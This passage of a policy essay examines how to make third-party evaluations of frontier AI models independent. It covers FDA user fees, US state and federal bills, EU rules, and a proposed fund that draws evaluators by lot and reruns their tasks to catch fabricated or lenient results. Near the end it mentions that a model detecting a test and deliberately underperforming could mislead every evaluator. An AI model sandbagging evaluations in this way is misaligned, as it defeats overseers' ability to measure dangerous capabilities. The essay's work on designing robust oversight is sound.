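Drug regulation is the best precedent. Kalkar and colleagues note that US drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the FDA's reviews, but the companies can't choose their reviewer or withhold trials that went badly. As a result, the FDA's files gave a more accurate picture of antidepressants than the medical journals did. This is stronger evidence for the value of compulsory disclosure than for the impartiality of the FDA's own verdicts, because the studies that found this used the FDA's records as their standard of comparison.

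Politicians can put pressure on an agency even when developers can't, and the US centre for testing AI looks vulnerable to this. A law could give the agency's head a fixed term, fund the agency for several years at a time and require it to publish its findings by a set date, which would make political interference more visible. The law could also let private evaluators examine the same models, so that if the government suppressed a finding, someone else would probably publish it.

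### What laws and bills require

Most of the US measures require independence without defining it closely. Kalkar and colleagues list those enacted or proposed by October 2026, including these:

| Measure | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, by "competent" auditors who are "financially independent" of AI developers |
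| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Voluntary state recognition for verifiers that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence for verifiers independent of the AI industry, which the state can revoke |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Assessment of the largest developers every six months by licensed verifiers |

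Illinois has the strongest wording, but its effect depends on what "financially independent" means. The phrase adds little if an auditor may take a fee from the developer it audits. Otherwise, somebody else has to pay, and the law would need something like a fund. According to AI Frontiers, developers would typically select and pay their verifiers under the FRONTIER AI Act as introduced. A revised version was before Congress in early December 2026.

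Accounts differ on whether the California bill passed. AI Frontiers reports that it failed, and describes a version that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues describe an enacted law that doesn't require developers to be evaluated. The legislature may have dropped the protection and passed the rest.

In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code specifies when they need independent outside assessments, as Koivula and Tlaie note. The developer appoints the evaluators, and the code makes an exception if the developer has searched for qualified ones and can't find any.

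The EU is stricter about the auditors of very large online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, such an auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and it may not serve for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still pays the auditor, and the rules resemble those for company auditors, so they probably have the same weakness: the auditor wants to keep the client until its term runs out.

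### Two evaluators drawn by lot and a third to repeat the work

A fund could combine several of these safeguards. Suppose ten evaluators are qualified to run a 100-task test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The fund draws two at random, and each runs the whole test separately. After both file their reports, the fund draws a third evaluator to repeat 20 of the tasks on the same version of the model, and nobody knows in advance which tasks will be repeated.

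The third evaluator's reruns would catch invented results. If an evaluator had made up the results of ten tasks, the third evaluator would have about a 90% chance of rerunning at least one of those tasks. A single mismatch wouldn't prove dishonesty, because a model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The fund would therefore also need the recorded output from every run.

The arrangement would also help with evaluators who don't try hard enough. If each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and they miss it for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they use the same methods, both could miss it almost 30% of the time. The fund should therefore prefer pairs that use different methods, even though this makes the draw less random.

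Leniency would take longer to detect. Suppose the scores of careful evaluators vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one evaluator's scores are biased by 3 points. The gap between two evaluators' scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7.1, and

models needed for the bias to be twice its standard error = (2 × 7.1 ÷ 3)² ≈ 22

If six developers each released a model every two months, and the ten evaluators shared the work equally, each evaluator would do about seven of these tests a year. At that rate, the fund would need about three years to identify the lenient evaluator. Outsiders could never identify a lenient auditor while each developer picks its own, because they couldn't tell whether the auditor was lenient or had safer clients.

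All three evaluators would miss some errors. They would test the copy of the model that the developer gave them, which might differ from the one it releases. A model that detected the test and performed below its ability could mislead all three. And if the tasks represented real attacks poorly, the scores would be a poor guide to those attacks even if they matched.

The design is also less suitable for reviews of a company's safety practices. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, longer than the typical gap between two models. A third reviewer also couldn't repeat the interviews, because the staff would have already heard the questions. The fund could still give two reviewers the same confidential documents and publish both conclusions. If the reviewers disagreed widely about the risk of a catastrophe, readers would know that the same evidence could lead to either conclusion, though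 not which one was right.
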